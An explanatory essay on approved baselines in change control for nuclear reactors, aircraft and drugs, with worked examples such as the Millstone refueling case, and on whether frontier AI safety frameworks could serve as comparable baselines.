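# The Approved Baseline That Change Control Needs, and Whether AI Safety Frameworks Can Supply One

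## What is a baseline, and why does change control need one?

A baseline is the fixed, identified version of a description or set of requirements against which people compare a proposed change. Regulators of hazardous technologies rely heavily on baselines. A company that wants to make a change starts from a text that an authority has already accepted, such as the final safety analysis report for a US nuclear reactor, the type design for an aircraft model, or the approved application and labeling for a drug. How far the change departs from that text determines how much review it gets and whether the authority has to agree first. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards that follow. They revise these frameworks as well as the systems. It is an open question whether a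 framework or some other document could serve as an AI developer's baseline, as the safety analysis report does for a reactor operator.

The general vocabulary comes from configuration management, the engineering discipline of keeping a product, its requirements and its documentation consistent as they all change. ISO's *Quality management* (2017), the guideline known as ISO 10007, defines a configuration baseline as approved information that establishes the characteristics of a product or service "at a point in time" and serves as the reference for work over the rest of its life. The date is essential because if engineers keep correcting a drawing, two people who consult it a week apart may compare the same proposal with different versions and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

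A fixed baseline can still change, but in recorded steps. Easterbrook's *Configuration Management Baseline Definitions* quotes the American industry standard EIA-649, which defines the current baseline as the configuration of a product or document plus its approved changes. SEBoK's *Baseline (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a reference work on systems engineering, adds that a baseline should change only through formal procedures.

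Those procedures are change control, the rules for deciding whether a change may go ahead and who must approve it beforehand. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2016) is a standard written mainly for the contractors who run the Department's nuclear facilities. Under this standard, change control is meant to keep the design requirements, the physical plant and the documents consistent with one another. A proposal goes to technical reviewers from the disciplines it might affect and to managers, who approve or reject it. After the work, someone tests the result and revises the documents.

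Fully reviewing every replaced bolt would halt a plant's work, so change control begins with screening changes to see whether they affect anything in the baseline that matters for safety. The U.S. Department of Energy lets contractors leave restroom plumbing out of the process and exempts the replacement of a failed part with one of the same make and model. But it warns that vendors sometimes change a component's materials or firmware without changing the model number. Small changes can also matter outside the discipline that proposes them. In one of the Department's examples, a maintenance crew temporarily removes a door for access, which affects fire protection or security.

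### A replacement pump

Suppose a plant's equipment list records a pump with a flow of 100 litres a second. The pump fails, the manufacturer no longer makes it, and the closest match available delivers 95. The plant's engineers have to decide whether the change is safe.

An engineer who has only the list can see that the new pump is 5 per cent weaker, but she can't tell whether the plant needed the missing 5 litres. If a second document states that the pump sends cooling water through a heat exchanger after a shutdown, she knows to look for overheating. She could have ended her review there if the pump were only used to wash floors, but for a cooling pump she still needs to know how much cooling is enough, and neither document states that.

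For that she needs the safety analysis that relies on the pump, because she can't tell from the pump itself how much flow the plant needs. Suppose the water may warm by at most 10°C as it passes through the heat exchanger. A litre of water absorbs about 4.18 kilojoules for each degree it warms, so 100 litres a second carry away about 4.18 megawatts, and 95 litres a second about 3.97. If the heat load in the safety analysis is 3.8 megawatts, the plant needs 91 litres a second and the new pump is large enough. If the load is 4.1 megawatts, the plant needs 98 litres a second and the same pump is too small.

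Configuration managers have names for the information the engineer was missing. The U.S. Department of Energy distinguishes a design requirement, here 100 litres a second, from the design basis, which explains why the requirement has that value. The design margin is the difference between the specified value and the lowest value that would still work. With a heat load of 3.8 megawatts, the margin is 9 litres a second, and the replacement uses 5 of them.

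The Department's pump example is easier because someone wrote down the limits in advance. An operator raises a pump's starting pressure setting from 60 to 62.5 pounds per square inch. The equipment database gives an acceptable range of 55 to 65, so the change generally needs no new design analysis. If the database holds no such requirement, the responsible engineers may have to recover it from old files or work it out again before they can evaluate the change. IAEA's *Configuration management in nuclear power plants* (2003), a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, notes that staff at older plants may not have ready access to the original "know-why".

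A recorded reason also guards against drift. If the plant later replaces the 95-litre pump with a 93-litre one, and then that one with a 90-litre one, each change looks trivial. But the last pump falls below the recorded minimum of 91 litres.

### What approval does

A written record such as "100 litres a second" becomes a baseline only when it is approved. In safety regulation, approval establishes which text is authoritative and records a judgment that a plant matching that text is safe enough.

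General standards mostly concern keeping the text fixed. GlobalSpec's *National Consensus Standard for Configuration Management* reproduces EIA-649's definition of approval as authorization that a product, process or piece of information is "complete and suitable for its use". Approval in this sense can mean only that the purchasing department may order from a drawing. ISO does ask whoever decides on a change to check that its consequences would be acceptable, but each organisation chooses who decides, and the consequences need not concern safety.

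The Department of Energy's nuclear safety rule requires an explicit safety judgment. Under the rule's definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, a facility's safety basis consists of a documented safety analysis and the hazard controls that give "reasonable assurance" of safe operation. The Department then writes a safety evaluation report that records whether the analysis is sufficient, why it approves the safety basis and on what conditions. A baseline accepted in this way is an approved safety basis. According to eCFR's *DOE approval of safety basis*, the government's online text of the rule, a contractor may not begin operating a new facility of the kinds covered until the Department has issued that report. The same section requires the contractor at an existing facility to keep following the approved safety basis while the Department considers an amended one.

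Either effect can occur without the other. A company may make revision 7 of a drawing official without anyone checking that the pump it shows is big enough. Or an inspector may find a plant safe after a week's visit but leave no list of what she looked at, so a year later nobody can tell whether a change departs from what she accepted. Change control under a regulator needs both, because a safety judgment carries over to a changed plant only where the plant still matches what was judged.

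No one could apply the Department's test for changes without the documented safety analysis. Under that test, according to FindLaw, an "unreviewed safety question" exists when the probability or consequences of an accident "previously evaluated in the documented safety analysis" could increase, when a type of accident not evaluated before becomes possible, or when the analysis itself may be inadequate.

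### Four properties of a usable baseline

To support change control, a baseline must be identified and versioned, specific enough to compare against, kept accurate, and accepted by someone other than the person proposing the change.

A title and version number identify the baseline, so two people can be sure they hold the same text. An archive of old versions lets them find out which version applied on the day of a decision.

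Specificity is harder. If the pump record had read "adequate flow", comparing the new pump with it would have left open whether 95 litres was adequate. A specific record doesn't need an exact number. It can give a range, such as 55 to 65 litres, or a description in words, if competent readers would usually agree on which changes depart from that description.

A precise baseline can still describe the plant incorrectly. If the old pump had worn down to 96 litres, comparing its replacement with the recorded 100 overstates what the plant loses. If someone has since connected a second source of heat, the recorded minimum of 91 is too low, and the comparison makes the replacement look safer than it is. Under *10 C.F.R. § 830.202*, the contractor must update the safety basis as the facility, the work and the hazards change, and must each year send the Department of Energy either the current analysis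 or a letter stating that nothing in it has changed.

Safety regulation goes further than configuration management by requiring someone else to accept the baseline. Under ISO's guideline, a company can approve its own baselines. Outside acceptance matters because the person who proposes a change usually wants it, and if he also controls the reference text, he can edit it to make the change look small. The party that accepts the baseline need not be a regulator in the usual sense. The Department of Energy approves safety bases for facilities that the government owns and contractors run, so it is separate from the contractor but has its own interest in the facilities.

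### Frontier AI safety frameworks

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, which safeguards follow and who decides. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most such risk management efforts remain voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

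Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" when, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI commits to not deploying a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development. Safeguards in the frameworks include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and measures that stop users from using its dangerous capabilities. The frameworks also include decision rules. Nine have conditions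 for halting deployment, eight have conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision.

### Changes to the system and changes to the rules

Because frameworks are open to revision, a developer can change either the system or the rules. Changes to the system include training a new model, giving the model new tools or removing a filter that blocked questions about pathogens. Changes to the rules include rewriting a threshold, dropping a required test or handing the decision to other people. In the pump example, swapping the pump changes the plant, while lowering the required minimum from 91 litres a second to 85 changes a rule and leaves the flow of water as it was.

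Changes to a model's safeguards and changes to a framework need different baselines. A reviewer judging the removal of a filter needs a record of the model and its safeguards before the change, including the model's test results with the filter in place. A framework that requires sufficient safeguards without naming the filters on any particular model cannot supply that record. When a threshold in the framework is rewritten, the reviewer needs the framework's previous text, and even a detailed record of the model cannot replace it.

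A developer can also change the model and the framework at the same time. Imagine a framework that requires stronger safeguards once a model lets novices complete 40 per cent of the steps in some laboratory task. A new model lets them complete 45 per cent, and in the week before release the developer raises the threshold to 50. The model complies with the current framework, and comparing the old and new frameworks shows only that a number has changed, not that the change affects this model. A reviewer needs both the old framework and the test results to see that the model is about to be released without the stronger safeguards it would have needed.

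Configuration management already covers documents as well as products. Easterbrook quotes a principle from EIA-649 that includes "any document", and the U.S. Department of Energy puts rewritten design requirements through change control just as it does replaced equipment.

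## What is the fixed reference in nuclear, aviation and drug regulation?

The baselines for reactors, aircraft and drugs contain different kinds of information. A reactor's safety analysis report describes the plant and explains why it is safe. An aircraft's type design specifies how to build it. A drug's approved application sets conditions for making the product and includes the exact wording of its labeling.

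### The reactor's safety analysis report

A company that wants to run a power reactor in the United States submits a final safety analysis report (FSAR) to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when it applies for an operating license. The report describes the plant, gives its design bases and operating limits, and analyzes how it would behave in accidents such as a broken coolant pipe or a dropped fuel assembly. NRC staff review the report and write a safety evaluation before the agency grants the license. The company, now the licensee, must then send the NRC periodic updates to keep the report current.

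The change rule, 10 CFR 50.59 (section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), lets a licensee alter its plant without asking the NRC if the alteration stays within bounds that depend on the final safety analysis report (FSAR). The NRC's predecessor adopted the rule in 1962. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice for a complete rewrite, gives the aim as permitting changes that maintain acceptable levels of safety "as documented in the SAR", the safety analysis report. While preparing the rewrite, the NRC asked whether to tie the rule to some other set of requirements. Few people addressed the question, and the agency kept the FSAR.

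Until 1999 a licensee needed approval if its change raised an "unreviewed safety question", a phrase the Department of Energy also uses in the rule for its own facilities. The NRC dropped the phrase because it confused whether a change is safe with whether the agency has to review it first. A licensee can be confident that a change improves safety and still need approval. The NRC also replaced a test about reductions in the "margin of safety" with more specific criteria.

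The rule's central phrase is "as described in the final safety analysis report (as updated)". eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines the facility as described as the equipment in the report, its design and performance requirements, and the evaluations showing that it will do its job. In the earlier example of the replacement pump, a report could therefore fix the pump itself, its flow of 100 litres a second, and the calculation that the plant needs at least 91.

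The NRC treats operating procedures in the same way. The procedures "as described" include any operator actions and response times assumed in the report. If an accident analysis is based on an operator closing a valve within ten minutes, a new procedure that allows fifteen is a change, even if the valve itself stays the same. The rule also covers tests and experiments that would take equipment outside the bounds of its design bases or conflict with the report's analyses.

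Under the rule, the report "as updated" includes changes that the licensee has evaluated since its last update. NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments*, guidance for the agency's inspectors, says that a licensee therefore can't rely only on the version it last submitted. For example, if a licensee submits an updated report in January, replaces a pump in March and proposes a new heat exchanger in June, its engineers have to compare the June proposal with the January report plus the pump change.

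### From the report to the eight criteria

A plant's description contains many details that don't matter for safety. Before the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999, commenters warned that even trivial additions might need a full evaluation, and most of those who wrote about the definition of a change wanted a way to screen out harmless ones. The rule now counts something as a change only if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will accomplish it.

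Screening depends on whether a change has an adverse effect. The NRC guidance treats as adverse any reduction in a component's capability, performance or reliability, and anything outside the ranges or safety analyses in the report. A change with only beneficial effects needs no further evaluation, but one with mixed or inconclusive effects does. A licensee also can't exclude equipment merely because it is not classified as safety-related.

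The relevant passage can be hard to find. A new steam pipe might overheat an electrical cabinet in the same room, but the report's section on steam pipes might not mention cabinets. The NRC guidance warns that a word search of the report may miss such indirect effects. The engineer has to know what the surrounding equipment does as well as where the report mentions the item she is changing.

The technical specifications are operating limits and requirements that form part of the license, so a licensee must obtain a license amendment to change them, whatever the answers to the other questions. Maintenance that returns the plant to the same configuration falls under a different rule. But if a temporary alteration made for maintenance will stay in place for more than 90 days while the reactor is at power, the licensee must also evaluate it under 50.59.

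The licensee checks the remaining changes against the eight criteria and must obtain an amendment before making a change that meets any of them. The table below paraphrases the criteria and quotes the words that refer to the report.

| Criterion | The change would... | Words that point to the FSAR |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident | "previously evaluated in" |
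| (ii) | cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions | "previously evaluated in" |
| (iii) | cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident | "previously evaluated in" |
| (iv) | cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction | "previously evaluated in" |
| (v) | create the possibility of an accident of a different type | "than any previously evaluated in" |
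| (vi) | create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | "than any previously evaluated in" |
| (vii) | exceed or alter a design basis limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | "as described in" |
| (viii) | depart from a method of evaluation behind the design bases or safety analyses | "described in" |

To judge whether a new valve makes an accident more frequent, an engineer has to know which accident, and how often the plant's analysts expected it before. To judge whether a change could create a new type of accident, she checks it against the accidents listed in the report. Suppose a plant starts storing hydrogen beside a building that houses emergency equipment. If the report doesn't cover an explosion there, the change may create an accident of a different type. If it does, she asks whether the change makes the explosion more frequent or its consequences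 worse.

The criterion on barriers covers changes to the rules as well as to the plant. The barriers include the metal cladding around the fuel and the containment building. A licensee whose modification would push the containment above its pressure limit can't avoid review by first raising the limit, because changing the limit also requires approval. Under NRC guidance, rewriting a performance requirement in the report can count as a change to the facility even if no hardware changes.

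Several key terms in the criteria are imprecise. The NRC guidance acknowledges that "important to safety" has no established definition, but argues that people can still apply the criteria because the safety analysis report already describes the equipment's functions and requirements. It interprets a "more than minimal" increase in accident frequency as one that is discernible and attributable to the change. Engineers must still use judgment, but about particular equipment and accidents.

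Licensees can't use an improvement on one criterion to offset a deterioration on another. If a change makes an accident more likely but less harmful, the smaller harm doesn't offset the greater likelihood. They also can't combine two separate changes so that an improvement in one hides a deterioration in the other. They may evaluate changes together only if the changes functionally depend on each other.

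The law fixes the reference to one document, the FSAR, but a competent evaluator may need several others to understand even a good one. According to the NRC guidance, an adequate evaluation often requires information from outside the FSAR, including the agency's safety evaluations, official correspondence and records of the original analyses.

The licensee must also keep a written explanation of why each change did not need an amendment. According to the eCFR text of the rule, the licensee sends the NRC brief descriptions and summaries at least every 24 months. It keeps records of facility changes until the license ends and records of procedure changes for five years. An inspector can use these records to trace how the plant changed from an earlier baseline and check the reasoning for each change.

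### Why the dose calculation needs a recorded dose

"Minimal" has a numerical meaning when the consequence is a radiation dose. The definition comes from NEI 96-07, an NRC-endorsed guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. According to the NRC guidance, an increase is minimal if it is no more than 10 per cent of the difference between the previous dose and the regulatory limit. The new dose must also not exceed any value given for that type of accident in the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's manual for reviewing license applications.

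In one possible accident, a falling fuel assembly breaks and releases radioactive iodine. Suppose the FSAR records a calculated thyroid dose of 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for someone at the edge of the site. The regulatory limit is 300 rem and the Standard Review Plan value is 75 rem. The licensee wants to alter a ventilation system, which would raise the calculated dose to 70 rem.

The calculation takes three steps:

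- The gap between the limit and the recorded dose is 300 − 50 = 250 rem.
- Ten per cent of the gap is 25 rem.
- The highest dose that counts as a minimal increase is 50 + 25 = 75 rem.

The new dose of 70 rem is below 75 rem and also satisfies the Standard Review Plan, so this increase doesn't require the licensee to get an amendment. The licensee still has to check the other criteria.

Now suppose the licensee knows the new dose, the limit and the Standard Review Plan value, but not the recorded dose of 50 rem. It can't complete the first step. If the earlier dose was 40 rem, the gap was 260 rem and the permitted increase was 26 rem, so the highest acceptable dose would be 66 rem and the same modification would require approval. It would require approval for any earlier dose below about 44.4 rem.

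The licensee can't rely on 70 rem being far below the legal limit of 300. Under 50.59 it needs both the limit and the recorded dose, which is how much of the limit the accepted analysis had already used, because the permitted increase shrinks as the recorded dose approaches the limit. With a limit of 5 rem for control room operators, a plant whose report records 1 rem may add 0.4, but one that records 4 rem may add only 0.1.

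Once the licensee updates the report to record 70 rem as the new dose, later evaluations start from 70. Under the 10 per cent rule alone, a licensee that began at 50 rem could raise the dose to 75, then to 97.5, then to nearly 118, each time using a tenth of the remaining gap. The Standard Review Plan value stops this sequence at 75, much as the recorded minimum flow ruled out the last in the series of weaker pumps.

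The NRC has reviewed and accepted doses above the Standard Review Plan's values at some plants. Its guidance leaves those acceptances in place, but the licensee needs prior approval for any further increase beyond a negligible amount and does not get another 10 per cent allowance.

A recorded dose also depends on the method used to calculate it. Suppose an old computer program gave 50 rem for the existing plant, and its replacement gives 40. After the ventilation change, the new program gives 70. Compared with the recorded 50, the increase is 20 rem, which is within the allowance of 25, but this comparison mixes two methods and understates the increase. If the engineers use the new program for both calculations, the increase is 30 rem, which exceeds the allowance of 26.

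The NRC's staff recognised this problem before the 1999 rewrite. They concluded in 1997 that comparing results from two methods was not a valid way to decide whether a change needed approval, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026. Engineers had to analyse the plant with the same valid method before and after the change. This is why methods have their own criterion. Without approval, a licensee may alter part of a method in the report only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another method only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended application.

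### The rule in October 2026

The NRC has proposed changes to 50.59, but the eight criteria still stand. The eCFR version, current to 9 July 2026, lists no amendment to the section after December 2024. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and the agency issued its reactor licensing proposal on 1 July 2026. It published the proposal in the Federal Register on 16 July with a 46-day comment period, the agency said at a public meeting (NRC, 2026).

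Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman expected the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October the NRC finalized a rule on using data from federal demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls it the first major reactor regulation completed under the executive order, which implies that the changes to 50.59 were still pending.

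The NRC proposal would give licensees another way to assess increases in the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. They could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would cause serious accidents, including damage to the reactor core and a large, early release of radioactive material. The model would have to fully cover the change, and the NRC must already have found it acceptable in another approved application. The plant would also have to maintain its safety margins and its layers of independent protection.

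This option would require its own baseline, because an engineer needs models of the plant before and after a change to calculate how the change affects the frequency of core damage. The proposal would leave the existing safety analyses in place. The other six criteria would still apply, including the consequence criteria, one of which is the basis for the dose calculation.

The proposed change for methods goes further. It would let a licensee replace a method in the FSAR without getting that replacement approved, as long as the licensee followed an NRC-approved program for checking models. The program would cover verification (testing whether software solves its equations correctly), validation against real-world data, and the measurement of uncertainty. The NRC argues that the current rule can make a licensee seek an amendment even to adopt a more accurate method. Under the proposal, the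 fixed reference would be the process for establishing that a method is credible, rather than the method itself.

That would remove some costly reviews but make the reference less direct. Engineers can see whether someone has changed an approved method by inspecting its text. To judge whether a new method satisfies an approved checking program, they also need the tests, the data and a criterion for adequate accuracy. The NRC would require a program tailored to each method because one generic process could not handle the differences among reactor designs and physical phenomena.

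The NRC has already accepted different criteria for changes to some new designs, because those designs have a different kind of baseline. A regulatory guide announced in June (Federal Register, 2026) endorses NEI 22-05 as an alternative to the criteria in 50.59. The alternative is for plants licensed under a methodology for reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant. These plants' licensing bases depend more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment.

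### The aircraft's type design

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft model by issuing a type certificate. The certificate covers the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations against which the FAA recorded the model's compliance. Under 14 CFR 21.31, the type design consists of:

- the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft's configuration and design features, with a list of those documents;
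- the dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes that define its structural strength;
- the airworthiness limitations, such as mandatory inspection intervals and replacement times for parts;
- for certain small aircraft, an optional inspection and maintenance program for pilots who own them;
- any other data that people need to determine "by comparison" the airworthiness, noise and emissions of later aircraft of the same type.

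The approved design needs this much detail because inspectors assess later aircraft "by comparison" with it. Once the FAA has approved the design, an inspector can check that a later aircraft matches it and is in a condition for safe operation, so the FAA doesn't repeat the whole certification program for every aircraft. She can check the alloy and thickness of a wing part, and the heat treatment in its production records, without recalculating the loads on the wing.

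Engineers use the same specification when they propose a new version. Under 14 CFR 21.93, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or other characteristics affecting airworthiness. Other changes are major, with separate classifications for changes that affect matters such as noise and emissions. The section sets no threshold in kilograms or percentage of structural strength for a major change, so engineers have to identify what the existing design requires and estimate the effect of departing from it.

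An extra 200 grams of paint spread over an aircraft's cabin walls will probably make no appreciable difference. On an aileron, a hinged surface that helps to roll the aircraft, the same weight can upset the balance around the hinge and contribute to flutter, a vibration that can destroy the wing. An engineer can use the drawings and specifications to identify where the paint goes, what balance the aileron must have and whether the new version still meets that requirement.

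Two brackets can have the same shape and weight but different strengths because a factory heated one for longer. A drawing of the shape would not show the difference. An aircraft's type design includes materials and processes as well as dimensions, so a new heat treatment is a visible departure from it.

The type design is a complete specification, but it doesn't necessarily explain why each value is sufficient. The manufacturer shows that through the tests and analyses it uses to demonstrate compliance with the airworthiness regulations. An engineer can tell from the specification that a bracket has become 5 per cent thinner. To decide whether the effect on strength is appreciable, she may also need the bracket's load calculation, just as the engineer replacing the pump needed the heat load.

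An approved baseline can also exist in full but be unavailable to someone who needs it. A company other than an aircraft's original manufacturer can seek a supplemental type certificate for a major modification, such as a new interior or a different engine. The original drawings and analyses often belong to the manufacturer, so a modifier without them may have to measure an aircraft and recreate parts of the analysis.

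The classification determines how the FAA approves a design change. For a major change, the applicant supplies data showing that the changed product complies with the relevant regulations. A manufacturer can approve a minor change through a method acceptable to the FAA before sending the agency the supporting data. Reactor licensees, by contrast, need no NRC approval for a change that meets none of the criteria in 50.59.

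Aircraft manufacturers must control their design data so that the factory uses only current, correct and approved versions. Approved changes become part of the data for the aircraft they apply to. An older aircraft may have a different approved configuration from a new one of the same model, so any reference to "the current design" must also specify the aircraft and its modifications.

As a further safeguard for larger changes, the FAA considers a change together with earlier relevant ones when deciding whether it is significant enough for newer airworthiness standards to apply. A change automatically counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. If the redesign is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat a substantially complete investigation, the applicant needs a new type certificate. The original specification still helps identify the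 differences, but the agency then no longer treats the old approval as a sufficient basis for the new design.

### The drug application and its labeling

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application includes the drug's composition, its manufacturing process, quality tests, results from animal and human studies, and proposed labeling. The FDA bases its approval on this material. The company reports later changes to the agency in supplements or annual reports, depending on their possible effect.

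Under 21 CFR 314.70, a drug company must notify the FDA of each change to a condition established in its approved application, except for variations the application already allows. Suppose an approved manufacturing process permits a drying temperature between 50 and 60°C. Moving from 52 to 58°C stays within that range, but moving to 65°C is a change the company must report, even if the tablets look identical. Without the recorded range, nobody could tell whether 58°C was an ordinary variation or a change. The FDA now uses the term "established conditions" for the parts of an application that bind a manufacturer in this way.

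The rule then sorts manufacturing changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. If the potential is substantial, the company needs approval before it distributes the changed product. If it is moderate, the company generally submits a supplement at least 30 days before distribution, though it may distribute some products as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. If it is minimal, the company describes the change in its annual report. In every case, the company must assess the effects of the change before distributing the product.

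These words refer to what is in the application. If a new supplier's ingredient contains 0.15 per cent of an impurity, it meets an approved limit of 0.2 per cent but not one of 0.1 per cent. The company still has to investigate other differences, because an ingredient that meets the limit for one impurity may contain new ones.

Labeling is a more exact reference. It covers the printed label on the container and the prescribing information for doctors, which includes approved uses, doses, warnings and known side effects. When the FDA approves an application subject to minor corrections in the draft labeling, the company has to make those corrections exactly as the agency directs. Anyone with the approved and proposed texts can then compare them word for word.

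The FDA requires applicants for generic drugs to provide a side-by-side comparison of their proposed labeling with the approved labeling for the original drug, marking and explaining every difference. Some differences are allowed, such as the manufacturer's name. Because the applicant has to point out a changed dose, the reviewer doesn't have to search two long documents for it.

A word-for-word comparison finds changes but doesn't show how much they matter. Suppose a drug's approved labeling states that doctors "should not" give it to patients with severe kidney disease. Deleting "not" would reverse the instruction, even though it changes fewer words than replacing "severe kidney disease" with "severe disease of the kidneys". Software can highlight both edits, but someone who understands the text has to decide how the company should report them.

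Most substantive labeling changes require the FDA's prior approval, while a company can make an editorial correction and report it in its annual report. If newly acquired safety information meets the FDA's evidence standard, the company can add or strengthen a warning and begin using the revised labeling when the agency receives its supplement, without waiting for approval. This exception generally doesn't let a company weaken a warning without prior approval.

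Adding a warning about liver damage changes the approved text, just as removing one would. The FDA lets the company add a warning faster than it could remove one, because a delay could leave doctors without important information. The agency can still review the new wording and object to it. Because the approved text is an exact baseline, the agency can see what the company added.

### Finding a difference and judging it

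A drug label's exact text makes differences easy to find, and so does an aircraft's complete type design if the people comparing designs have access to it. A nuclear plant's safety report may take more work to search, but its analyses help an engineer judge a difference because they connect a component to the accidents in which the plant relies on it. No regulator uses only one kind of information. A drug application contains studies and manufacturing specifications as well as labeling, and aircraft engineers use compliance analyses alongside the type design.

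The table compares the main reference in each regime. For drugs, it distinguishes the labeling from the rest of the application where the difference matters.

| | Nuclear reactors | Aircraft | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reference | FSAR as updated | Type design | Approved application, including labeling |
| Kind of reference | Description with analysis | Complete specification | Exact text for labeling; specified conditions for manufacturing |
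| Who accepts it | NRC, through licensing | FAA, through type certification | FDA, through approval of the application |
| How it stays current | Periodic updates, plus evaluated changes since the last one | Approved design changes and controlled design data | Supplements and annual reports |
| How the change rule uses it | Refers to what the report describes or has "previously evaluated" | Classifies the effects of a change in type design | Covers changes to conditions established in the approved application |
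| Changes without prior regulatory approval | Changes that need no new technical specification and meet none of the eight criteria | Minor changes still need approval, but through a simpler method | Annual-report changes and some changes reported in supplements |
| Judgment that remains | Whether an increase is more than minimal | Whether an effect is appreciable | Whether a changed condition could harm the product, or changed words alter the advice |

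## What happens when the baseline is missing or out of date?

For the first 18 years of 50.59, no rule required reactor licensees to periodically update the safety analysis report against which they compared proposed changes. The NRC added that requirement in 1980. Fifteen years later, questions about refueling at one Connecticut plant led the agency to discover inaccurate reports at a number of other plants.

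### The updating rule of 1980

An FSAR often consisted of several documents. A company filed the original with its license application, then sent supplements and amendments, some in answer to the NRC's questions. The NRC told licensees to merge these papers into one document that could serve as the baseline for later changes in *Periodic Updating of Final Safety Analysis Reports* (1980), the notice for the new rule. Five plants licensed before 1963 had no single document comparable to an FSAR.

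An engineer looking up a cooling pump's flow rate might have found 100 litres a second in the original report, 110 in a reply to the regulator two years later, and 95 in a letter about a replacement. She would have had to work out which document was the latest, and whether it superseded the others, before she could compare anything with the recorded flow.

Under the rule, each licensee had to:

- file a complete, merged report within 24 months, and replacement pages at least once a year after that;
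- include every change up to six months before each filing;
- mark the altered passages, date or number each page change, and supply a list of the current pages;
- identify the changes it had made under 50.59, and have an officer certify that the revision presented changes accurately.

A licensee had to correct any analysis in the FSAR that its later work for the NRC had shown to be wrong, but the NRC didn't ask for new analyses.

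Of the 31 people who commented on the proposal, 17 supported it, 11 opposed it and three were neutral. Some asked whether new pages would reopen approvals the NRC had already given. The agency answered that the proposal was only a reporting requirement. Its staff might review the new pages but would not formally approve them, and would treat them as the licensee's position. An updated FSAR therefore combines text the agency reviewed before licensing the plant with text it has only received. An error in an update can become part of the reference without anyone outside the company accepting it.

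Some older plants got more time. The NRC was already comparing 11 of them with its current licensing requirements in the Systematic Evaluation Program, and it expected that work to yield a complete FSAR for each. *Periodic Updating of Final Safety Analysis Reports (FSARs)*, a letter the NRC sent in December 1980, reminded licensees that these plants were excused from updating until the program ended. Millstone Unit 1 in Waterford, Connecticut, went through the program, according to an NRC report on the plant, so its owner probably had longer than most to produce an updated report.

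### Refueling at Millstone Unit 1

When workers refuel a reactor like Millstone 1, they move some or all of the fuel into a pool of water. Used fuel keeps producing heat as its radioactive material decays, though less each day. The heat that the pool's cooling system must remove depends on how much fuel they move and how long after shutdown they move it.

Millstone's FSAR covered two cases. In the normal case, workers moved about a third of the core into the pool after 150 hours, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the case labeled "abnormal" or "emergency", they moved the full core after 250 hours, and the pool also needed the reactor's shutdown cooling system.

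According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), the plant's owner, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, instead began moving the full core before 250 hours in ten refueling outages between 1974 and 1991. In seven of those, it began before 150 hours. In another outage, it moved part of the core before 150 hours. Starting early was a change to the plant as the FSAR described it, so 50.59 required a written evaluation each time, but the company wrote none.

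In most of these outages the pool received more heat than its own heat exchangers were designed to remove, and nobody had checked beforehand that it could take the extra heat. The operators connected the shutdown cooling system to help cool the pool, and between 1980 and 1991 they did so without a written procedure. The two systems together always had enough capacity, and the water never exceeded its design limit of 150°F (about 66°C). The NRC found no actual safety consequences.

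The mismatch also undermined the review of another change. In 1988 the company asked the NRC for permission to store more used fuel in the pool. To check whether the cooling system could handle the heat, its engineers assumed that the plant would offload a third of the core after 150 hours or the full core after 250 hours. The NRC later found that no one who prepared or reviewed the request had asked whether the plant refueled that way. The calculation was meant to cover the worst conditions in the pool, but most actual offloads produced more heat than the engineers had assumed.

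### How the mismatch came to light

Someone raised the issue in June 1992, and the company reported it to the NRC in October 1993 without giving the dates of at least seven outages in which it had started early. The issue became a public dispute in 1995, when George Galatis and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC to refuse a pending license amendment on refueling. The NRC (1996) later summarized their allegation that the owner had knowingly violated its license for about 20 years. The agency held a public meeting near the plant on 8 November 1995, and the next day the NRC (1995) announced that it had approved full-core offloads under new safeguards.

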